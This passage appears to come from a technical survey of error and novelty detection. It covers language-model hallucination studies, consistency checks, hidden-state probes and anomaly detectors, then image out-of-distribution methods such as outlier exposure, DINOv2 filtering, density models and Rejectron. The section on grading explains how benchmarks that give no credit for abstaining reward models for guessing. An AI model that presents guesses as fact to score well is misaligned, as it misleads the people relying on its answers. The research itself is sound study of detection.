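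Another objection is that the Alice and Bob story describes Bob as the weaker student and has him answer the questions, so a wrong answer might be a reasonable continuation. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more neutral introductions, including plain requests for accuracy. Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, had previously answered "polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an introduction with the instruction to "create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

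Across three models and four kinds of introduction, models wrongly answered 3.7% to 13.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six. The introduction may not be the only cause, because the second prompt also had fewer worked examples, and a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will often get it right six times in a row.

To check that their test separates errors on known and unknown facts, the researchers tried to correct both kinds by steering. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values as it answers. Here, the list was the average of those values for right answers minus their average for wrong ones. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that passed the test, but only 5% to 7% on questions the model failed all six times. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both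 kinds remained.

With the neutral introductions, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Certain errors made up a much smaller share of all answers on known facts. Mistral gave wrong answers to about 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer, and 17.6% of those errors were certain by the probability measure, so certain errors affected roughly 0.9% of these questions. The same calculation gives about 3.6% for Natural Questions.

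These errors also tend to recur on the same questions. The researchers collected Mistral's certain errors on Natural Questions under two introductions. Of the questions in either set, about 41% were in both, compared with about 14% for equally large random samples of its errors. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion. All these models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those systems.

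Simhi and colleagues then compared ways of withholding wrong answers, using the share of certain errors that each one catches:

score = (certain errors caught) / (all certain errors)

Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. Methods that withhold uncertain answers came next and did much worse on errors made with high certainty than on errors in general, partly because the test selects errors that certainty measures miss. The best methods were probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal values as input. Training a probe on a larger share of high-certainty errors improved the results by another one to five percentage points.

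### Errors repeated in every sample

Many detectors for language models ask the same question several times and flag the answer if the samples differ. This works when the model is guessing, but it misses the error when every sample gives the same wrong answer. An ensemble has the same problem when all its networks have learned the colour rule.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same as that answer. They tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The self-consistent share of all errors therefore grew with model size.

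A short calculation shows how badly a disagreement detector should do on them. Each repeated error gets the lowest possible score. A right answer with the same perfect agreement ties with it, and a right answer with any disagreement looks more suspicious. AUROC counts a tie as half, so

AUROC = ½ · (share of right answers with perfect agreement)

This can't exceed 0.5. If 80% of right answers have perfect agreement, it is 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

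Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the science questions and TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
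| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy does about as badly on repeated errors as the calculation predicts. The few values slightly above 0.5 presumably arose because the detector drew new samples, some of which disagreed. Its good results on varying errors also follow partly from the study's design, since the researchers had sorted the errors by how much the sampled answers agreed. The other detectors don't compare samples, so their lower scores on repeated errors are better evidence that these errors are harder to detect. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer usually has a high probability, and the model tends to rate it as correct when asked.

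The same limit appears in much stronger models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then added a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and withholds the answer if they aren't. The paper reports accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus that score.

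| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check needs only one extra answer and a comparison, yet it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models. It removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers, but that model had already withheld far more answers than the others. For most of the errors that passed, the model had given the same wrong answer twice, or had at least judged its two answers consistent. More samples would probably catch some of these errors, but not those that the model makes every time.

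### Detectors that read hidden states

At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Hidden states contain more information than the output probabilities, just as an image classifier's representation contains more than its logits. Probes use hidden states to predict whether an answer is right. Unlike the novelty detectors for images, probes learn from labelled examples of errors.

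Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network on the hidden state of the answer's last token. It was the best detector of repeated errors that used only the model itself, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, so the hidden states carry some information about these errors. The AUROC of 0.86 was for one model on TriviaQA. By the earlier bound on identical representations, at most 28% of that model's repeated errors on TriviaQA can have had hidden states distributed exactly like those of right answers.

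The probe did worse when the researchers trained it on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors. Both kinds of question were still ordinary for the language model, so the experiment doesn't show how a probe would do on inputs unlike anything the model learned from, where the model's hidden states may be unusual too.

Changing the prompt affects a probe's performance less than changing the questions does. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise errors on facts the model knows, using prompts with one kind of introduction, and tested it on prompts with the others. For Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, the probe performed within five percentage points of one trained on the test introduction. This transfer is useful because the introductions produced rather different errors, with an overlap of only 29% to 47% between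 any two.

Tan and colleagues conclude from the drop in detection performance on repeated errors that a model's own hidden states may not be enough to detect them. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they tried only one kind of probe on one token at one layer. The information needed to detect these errors could be elsewhere in the network or in a form that the probe didn't learn to use.

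As a remedy, they had a second language model read the question and the answer, trained another probe on its hidden states, and combined the two scores. On questions from the unfamiliar set, this raised AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.79 and 0.88. This may work because different models repeat different errors. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated errors on some questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them. Some of the gain may also come from the second model's greater knowledge. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best results came from ignoring that model's probe and using only the score from a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family.

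Probes may miss kinds of error that their training labels don't include. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed an approach that doesn't need examples of errors. It compares a model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on trusted inputs, and flags the new input if the model seems to reach its answer differently. EleutherAI, another nonprofit, has tested such detectors.

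The approach resembles using Mahalanobis distance on an image classifier's representations, and has the same two difficulties. Internal activity can be unusual when the answer is right, as with the street scenes at dusk, or ordinary when the answer is wrong, which is plausible for a repeated error on a familiar kind of question. Neither Tan and colleagues nor the *HACK* experiments included a detector of this type, so their results don't show whether it would catch the errors that probes miss.

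### Grading that rewards guessing

Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a language model a "hallucination." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation for many false answers, with one part for each stage of training.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and they prove that

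share of false statements ≥ 2 · (error rate at judging validity) − (small terms)

Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. This prediction assumes that there are many more wrong answers than right ones and that the model is calibrated in a weak sense.

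Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · L

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns zero. Answering then has a positive expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, any guess that might be right beats abstaining. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore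 favour ones that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide when to abstain. They tested this in their 2026 experiment with the same four leading models. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had average scores below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that less than 90% of the answers given were right. The scores don't show whether the models were too confident or answered when their confidence was too low to justify it.

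This account fits errors in which the model has low confidence but presents its answer as fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A detector that compares samples would flag such an answer, and grading that penalizes wrong answers would favor withholding it.

The argument doesn't explain high-confidence errors. Under the rule above, a model that assigns 99% to a wrong answer should give that answer at any penalty below 99 points. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors in *HACK* either, because the model had given the right answer six times. Penalties during training might still lower a model's confidence on questions like those in the training set, but the argument doesn't show that they would do so on new kinds of questions.

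Kalai and colleagues list other causes. One is false statements in the training text, which a model may reproduce. Another is a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, plausibly because it receives words as tokens rather than letters. A related model that first spells the word out counts correctly. A third is a prompt that differs substantially from the training text. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may answer wrongly.

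OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining is a reasonable remedy for guesses about facts such as a person's birthday, but it would not stop a model from giving a wrong answer to which it assigns 99% probability.

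## Detectors given information from outside the classifier

If a classifier's representation lacks the evidence that an input is novel, a detector has to get that evidence from somewhere else. Researchers have tried examples of novel inputs, second networks, models of how probable an input is, and unlabelled inputs collected while the classifier is in use. Each adds information, but sometimes that information shows only that an input is different, not that the difference matters.

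### Training on examples of novelty

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a trained classifier and continue its training with a large collection of unrelated images, the outliers. The network must still label familiar images correctly, but it must spread its probability evenly over the K classes when it receives an outlier. The loss is

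average over familiar images of [−log p(correct label)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ]

where λ sets the weight of the outliers (0.5 for images). With two classes, the second bracket is 0.69 for an outlier with even probabilities and 2.31 for one that the network labels with 99% confidence. The detector itself is still softmax confidence.

The outliers for small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web. For larger images, they came from about 21,000 ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000. The table gives average AUROC over several sets of novel images.

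| Familiar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| 365 kinds of scene | 0.665 | 0.906 |

(The paper's false-positive rates treat novel inputs as the positives, so they are not FPR@95 in the usual sense.)

The gains are large, and some carry over to very different images. After training on natural scenes as outliers, the house-number classifier could detect emojis as outliers too. Other test images, such as the CIFAR photographs, were probably less new to the network. Those photographs also appear in 80 Million Tiny Images, and although Hendrycks and colleagues removed them, others of the same classes presumably remained.

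Variety among the outliers matters more than their number. When the researchers used noisy copies of familiar images as outliers, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other novel inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved as they raised the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30, but hardly improved beyond 30. A CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing from CIFAR-10 outliers.

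Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unseen classes, but not of handwritten digits, and it reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images, and a familiar object in an unusual form can resemble them. Outlier exposure may therefore be a poor choice for a hospital that wants its classifier to handle images from another hospital's scanner. Accuracy on familiar images also fell, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ to keep that drop negligible. The two groups used different outliers, which may explain the disagreement.

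Another option is to add an "other" class and train it on the outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The added class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is an extreme case, since two classes are a poor sample of everything else, and more varied examples would probably help. But when Hendrycks and colleagues combined outlier exposure with a reject class, the reject class detected novelty less well than low confidence did.

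### A second network with broader features

The theorem on domain feature collapse suggests using a network whose training gave it a reason to keep the missing features. Yang and colleagues place DINOv2 in front of an ordinary detector. They call this domain filtering:

1. Compute DINOv2's representation of every training image, without training DINOv2 any further.
2. Measure the distance from each training image to its 50th nearest neighbour, and set a threshold that 99% of the training images pass.
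3. Measure the same distance for a new image, and flag the image if the distance exceeds the threshold.
4. If the image passes, score it with an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's own representation.

The table gives average FPR@95 for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers, again without the rock collection. ReAct is a score that limits unusually large features before computing the logits.

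| Detector | Novel classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 distance alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours with filter | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance with filter | 60.0% | 11.8% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| ReAct with filter | 72.3% | 4.1% |

DINOv2 easily separates a digit from a tissue sample, but its distances don't reliably indicate whether a tissue sample belongs to a known type. The filter therefore removes most of the out-of-domain misses and leaves the in-domain ones almost unchanged. The weaker result with Mahalanobis distance is odd, because the filter is the same in all three cases. The cause is probably how the researchers combined the two scores, not a lack of information in DINOv2.

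Some of the errors that the filter prevents could happen in practice. For example, a mislabelled file could send a chest X-ray to a classifier of colon tissue. ReAct accepted 41.0% of such X-rays without the filter and 0.4% with it. Yang and colleagues assume that both kinds of medical image are new to DINOv2. If they are right, the filter works even in domains that DINOv2 wasn't trained on.

The filter depends on clean training data. The rock collection contains oddities such as a photograph of a marble countertop, and these loosened the threshold so much that the filter with nearest neighbours missed 52.5% of images from other domains. Letting 98% of the training images pass, instead of 99%, reduced this to 27.9%. It also causes more false alarms, since a filter that rejects 2% of the training images will reject at least about 2% of familiar images in use.

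### The Adjacent OOD benchmark

A second network that learns without labels would be easier to build for a specialised domain, but by the label blindness theorem it may discard the information that distinguishes the classes. Yang, Yu and Desell designed the Adjacent OOD benchmark to test this. They held out a random quarter of each collection's classes as novel, so that familiar and novel images differed little except in class. The collections covered seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food, and they repeated each test three times with different classes held out. The table gives AUROC.

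| Detector | Expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance, trained to match altered copies of a photograph | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Mahalanobis distance, trained to recognise rotations | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Diffusion model | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The diffusion detector hides parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, has a model trained on familiar images fill them in, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A model that has learned to draw cars can restore an unfamiliar car about as well as a familiar one, so a low score for the unfamiliar car is unsurprising.

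Only CLIPN beat the plain classifier, and only on cars and food. CLIPN is a relative of CLIP that learned from captioned web images and needs no training on the familiar images. Many of its training captions give a car's make and model, so it had probably already learned about the "novel" cars. Captions with the word "angry" were less useful, since some described pictures without a face, such as one of a clenched fist. (The table shows one of CLIPN's three scores, and the best of the three on expressions was 0.587.) Outside information helps when it covers the difference between the familiar and novel classes, which a developer can't assume.

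Labels didn't solve the problem either, since the classifier trained with them reached only about 0.7 on expressions and cars.

### Models of how probable an image is

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of p(x) might expose fooling images. The idea is appealing because such a model is trained without labels, which could lead it to discard features, and it should assign unfamiliar images low probability.

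Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign a higher probability density to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured p(x) in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while images of house numbers averaged only 2.39. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so Glow gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

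Two other types of model had the same problem, and so did Glow when it was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The problem did not appear when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, which got lower densities. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the data. If the pixel values in the training images spread widely around an average, the density is highest at that average, so plain images whose values all lie near it get higher densities than the training images.

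Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model answers the wrong question. In their example, familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, novel inputs come from a bell curve centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The density model is also a bell curve, and its centre is adjustable. Working the example through gives these figures:

| Centre of the density model | Fit to familiar inputs | AUROC | FPR@95 |
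|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect | 0.855 | 48% |
| Far below 0 | Extremely poor | 0.921 | 36% |

The perfect model flags any number far from 0, including −2. But −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve as under the novel one, so flagging it is a mistake. The badly fitting model simply treats larger numbers as more novel, which is the right order here. A detector needs the ratio

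p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

and a density model provides only the denominator. The two tend to diverge in practice as well. When Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to a ResNet-50's representations of ImageNet photographs and then deliberately made the fit worse, detection of unseen classes improved steadily.

Density also depends on details that may be irrelevant to the user. Suppose half of the training photographs show 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half show 10 breeds of cat. An accurate model will assign each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed, although a detector meant to find animals other than dogs and cats should accept both.

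One reply is to measure whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In a bell-shaped distribution over 1,000 independent features, the density is highest at the point where every feature is 0, but nearly all examples lie about 32 units (√1,000) from that point. A detector that measured this distance would flag the point as atypical. Li and colleagues object that a detector that measured the average of the features would classify the same point as perfectly typical, so someone still has to choose what to measure.

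Outlier exposure is another possible fix. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a density model called PixelCNN++ to give outliers a lower density than CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 on house numbers and from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100. Reversing the original score would have done better on house numbers, at 0.842, but it would have accepted random noise, which the original score detected perfectly. Outlier exposure works more generally than reversing the score, but novel inputs that resemble the training data remain hard to detect.

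More powerful generators have not removed the difficulty. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which detected wildlife photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures. Its ability to generalise, which is useful in a generator, let it restore noisy pictures of textures accurately without training on that collection, and this made it a worse detector.

### Unlabelled inputs from use

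All the detectors above score one input at a time. This leaves them open to repetition, because a spammer who finds a single image that the filter passes can send it thousands of times. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, therefore give the method a whole batch of inputs from actual use, without labels. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a family of possible rules, and find a rule h in it that fits the labelled training examples.
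2. Search the family for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining inputs with h.

In the white dog example, suppose h is the colour rule, ε is 2% and 50 of 1,000 new photographs show white dogs. A rule based on noses fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h on those 50, or 5% of the batch, so Rejectron rejects them without needing a label for any of them. If only 10 photographs showed white dogs, the disagreement would be 1%, below ε, and Rejectron would accept them and label them as cats.

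The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the correct rule belongs to the family, it agrees with h on the training examples. Whenever h is wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the search can find the correct rule, or one that disagrees even more, so the algorithm can't stop yet. With n labelled examples and n unlabelled inputs, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, h mislabels at most 2ε of future inputs from the same source as the batch and Rejectron rejects at most ε of familiar ones, where

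ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. The guarantee holds whatever the new inputs are. By contrast, Fang and colleagues showed that no such general guarantee is possible for methods that see only familiar examples.

The amount of data required is a serious limitation. With d = 10, δ = 5% and n = 100,000 examples of each kind, ε is about 10%. Reducing it to 1.2% takes ten million of each. With d at one million, which is modest for a neural network, ε stays above 100% until n reaches roughly 160 million. Much of this data requirement is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no method can bring errors and rejections below the order of √(d/n).

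The other price is abstention, and the theorem limits it only for familiar inputs. In use,

share rejected ≤ share of familiar inputs rejected + distance between the two distributions

where the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. If the system rejects 1% of familiar inputs and the distance is 0.3, it may reject up to 31% of the inputs it receives. If the distance is 1, it may reject all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that these rejections could fall unevenly on people. Their example is face images, where a training set of mostly light-skinned people would lead to more rejections for everyone else, and they advise collecting better data instead.

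The guarantee also assumes that the right labels don't change between training and use and that some rule in the family is always correct. If the best rule errs on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay much below the order of 10%. The inputs must also arrive in batches. This could work for a moderator who reruns the check every day and removes offensive images late, but not for a self-driving car, which has to decide at once.

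In a small experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. They used a variant called URejectron, which ignores the labels and looks for any two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many new ones. The classifier was highly accurate on the letters URejectron accepted, and most of the rejected letters were capitals. In a second test, they included many copies of letters that the classifier got wrong, and URejectron rejected mostly those. URejectron can also reject inputs that the classifier labels correctly, because neither of the two rules has to be the classifier itself.

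### Unexplained content and missing measurements

Dietterich and Guyer argued that most detectors respond to missing familiar features and hardly at all to new ones. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to measure the new ones directly, by asking how much of an image the network's own computation leaves unexplained. They use a B-cos network, whose whole computation for an input x reduces to a single weighted sum, w(x) · x. Training encourages the weights w(x) to line up with the parts of the image that support the answer. The novelty score is

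1 − cosine similarity of w(x) and x

The score is low when the weights match the image and high when much of the image matches nothing in the weights. The full detector adds this score to the distance from the two nearest training examples. It compares the weights with the pixels to detect defects such as scratches, and with the values in a later layer to detect unfamiliar objects.

The tests treat one class as normal and others as novel. The hardest test pairs each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class most easily confused with it. Adding the novelty score to the distance raised detection from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves, but left it at 0.83 for trucks against pickup trucks. Sivaprasad and Fritz report an average gain of more than 2.5 percentage points over the best earlier method, but the AUROCs they list for eight collections average 0.946 for the new method and 0.939 for the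 earlier one, a gain of 0.7 points. They also report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies, but they chose the thresholds using the true labels of the test images, which a real system wouldn't have.

Sometimes the input lacks the evidence needed to identify an unknown class. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a clinic without a CT scanner, where doctors record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on these records doesn't learn that lung cancer is a separate disease, and reanalysing the same symptoms won't reveal it. The paper's method sets aside low-confidence predictions, collects several candidate measurements for a sample of patients, keeps the measurement that reduces errors most and retrains the model with it.

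This method recovers information that no detector discussed so far could supply, but it assumes that confident predictions are correct. A patient with cancer whom the model confidently labels as asthmatic would never be among the suspicious cases. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that nobody could label such cases correctly from the existing measurements. That is a fair defence of the method's scope, but the method still misses confident errors.

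### Difference and novelty that matters

None of these experiments included the white dog, but their mechanisms suggest how the detectors would handle it. A useful comparison is a brown cat photographed on snow, which the colour rule still classifies correctly even though the training photographs contained no snow. A good detector would flag the dog and accept the cat.

| Added information | White dog | Brown cat on snow |
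|---|---|---|
| Outliers or an "other" class | Flagged if the outliers include similar dogs | Flagged if the outliers include many snowy scenes |
| Distance in DINOv2 | Probably accepted, since it resembles the training dogs | Probably accepted |
| Density model | Depends on the pixels, not on the animal | Depends on the pixels, not on the animal |
| Unlabelled batch (Rejectron) | Flagged if there are enough of them and the family has a rule based on noses | Flagged if there are enough of them and the family has a rule based on backgrounds |
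| Unexplained content | Probably accepted, since the colour rule leaves every animal's nose unexplained | Possibly flagged, since the snow is unexplained too |

Rejectron comes closest to testing for novelty that matters, because it rejects an input only when the training data don't determine its label. But if the family of rules it considers includes one such as "any animal on snow is a dog", which fits the training photographs as well as the correct rule does, Rejectron will reject a cat on snow. A developer who knows that backgrounds are irrelevant can leave such rules out, but that knowledge can't come from the training photographs.

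The problem with using DINOv2 is probably the score. DINOv2's features very likely distinguish dogs from cats of any colour, but the distance to the nearest training images doesn't take into account which animals those images show. If most of the training images nearest to the white dog in DINOv2's features show dogs and the classifier answers "cat", the disagreement is a reason to send the photograph to a person. The brown cat's nearest images would mostly show cats, so the same check wouldn't flag it.
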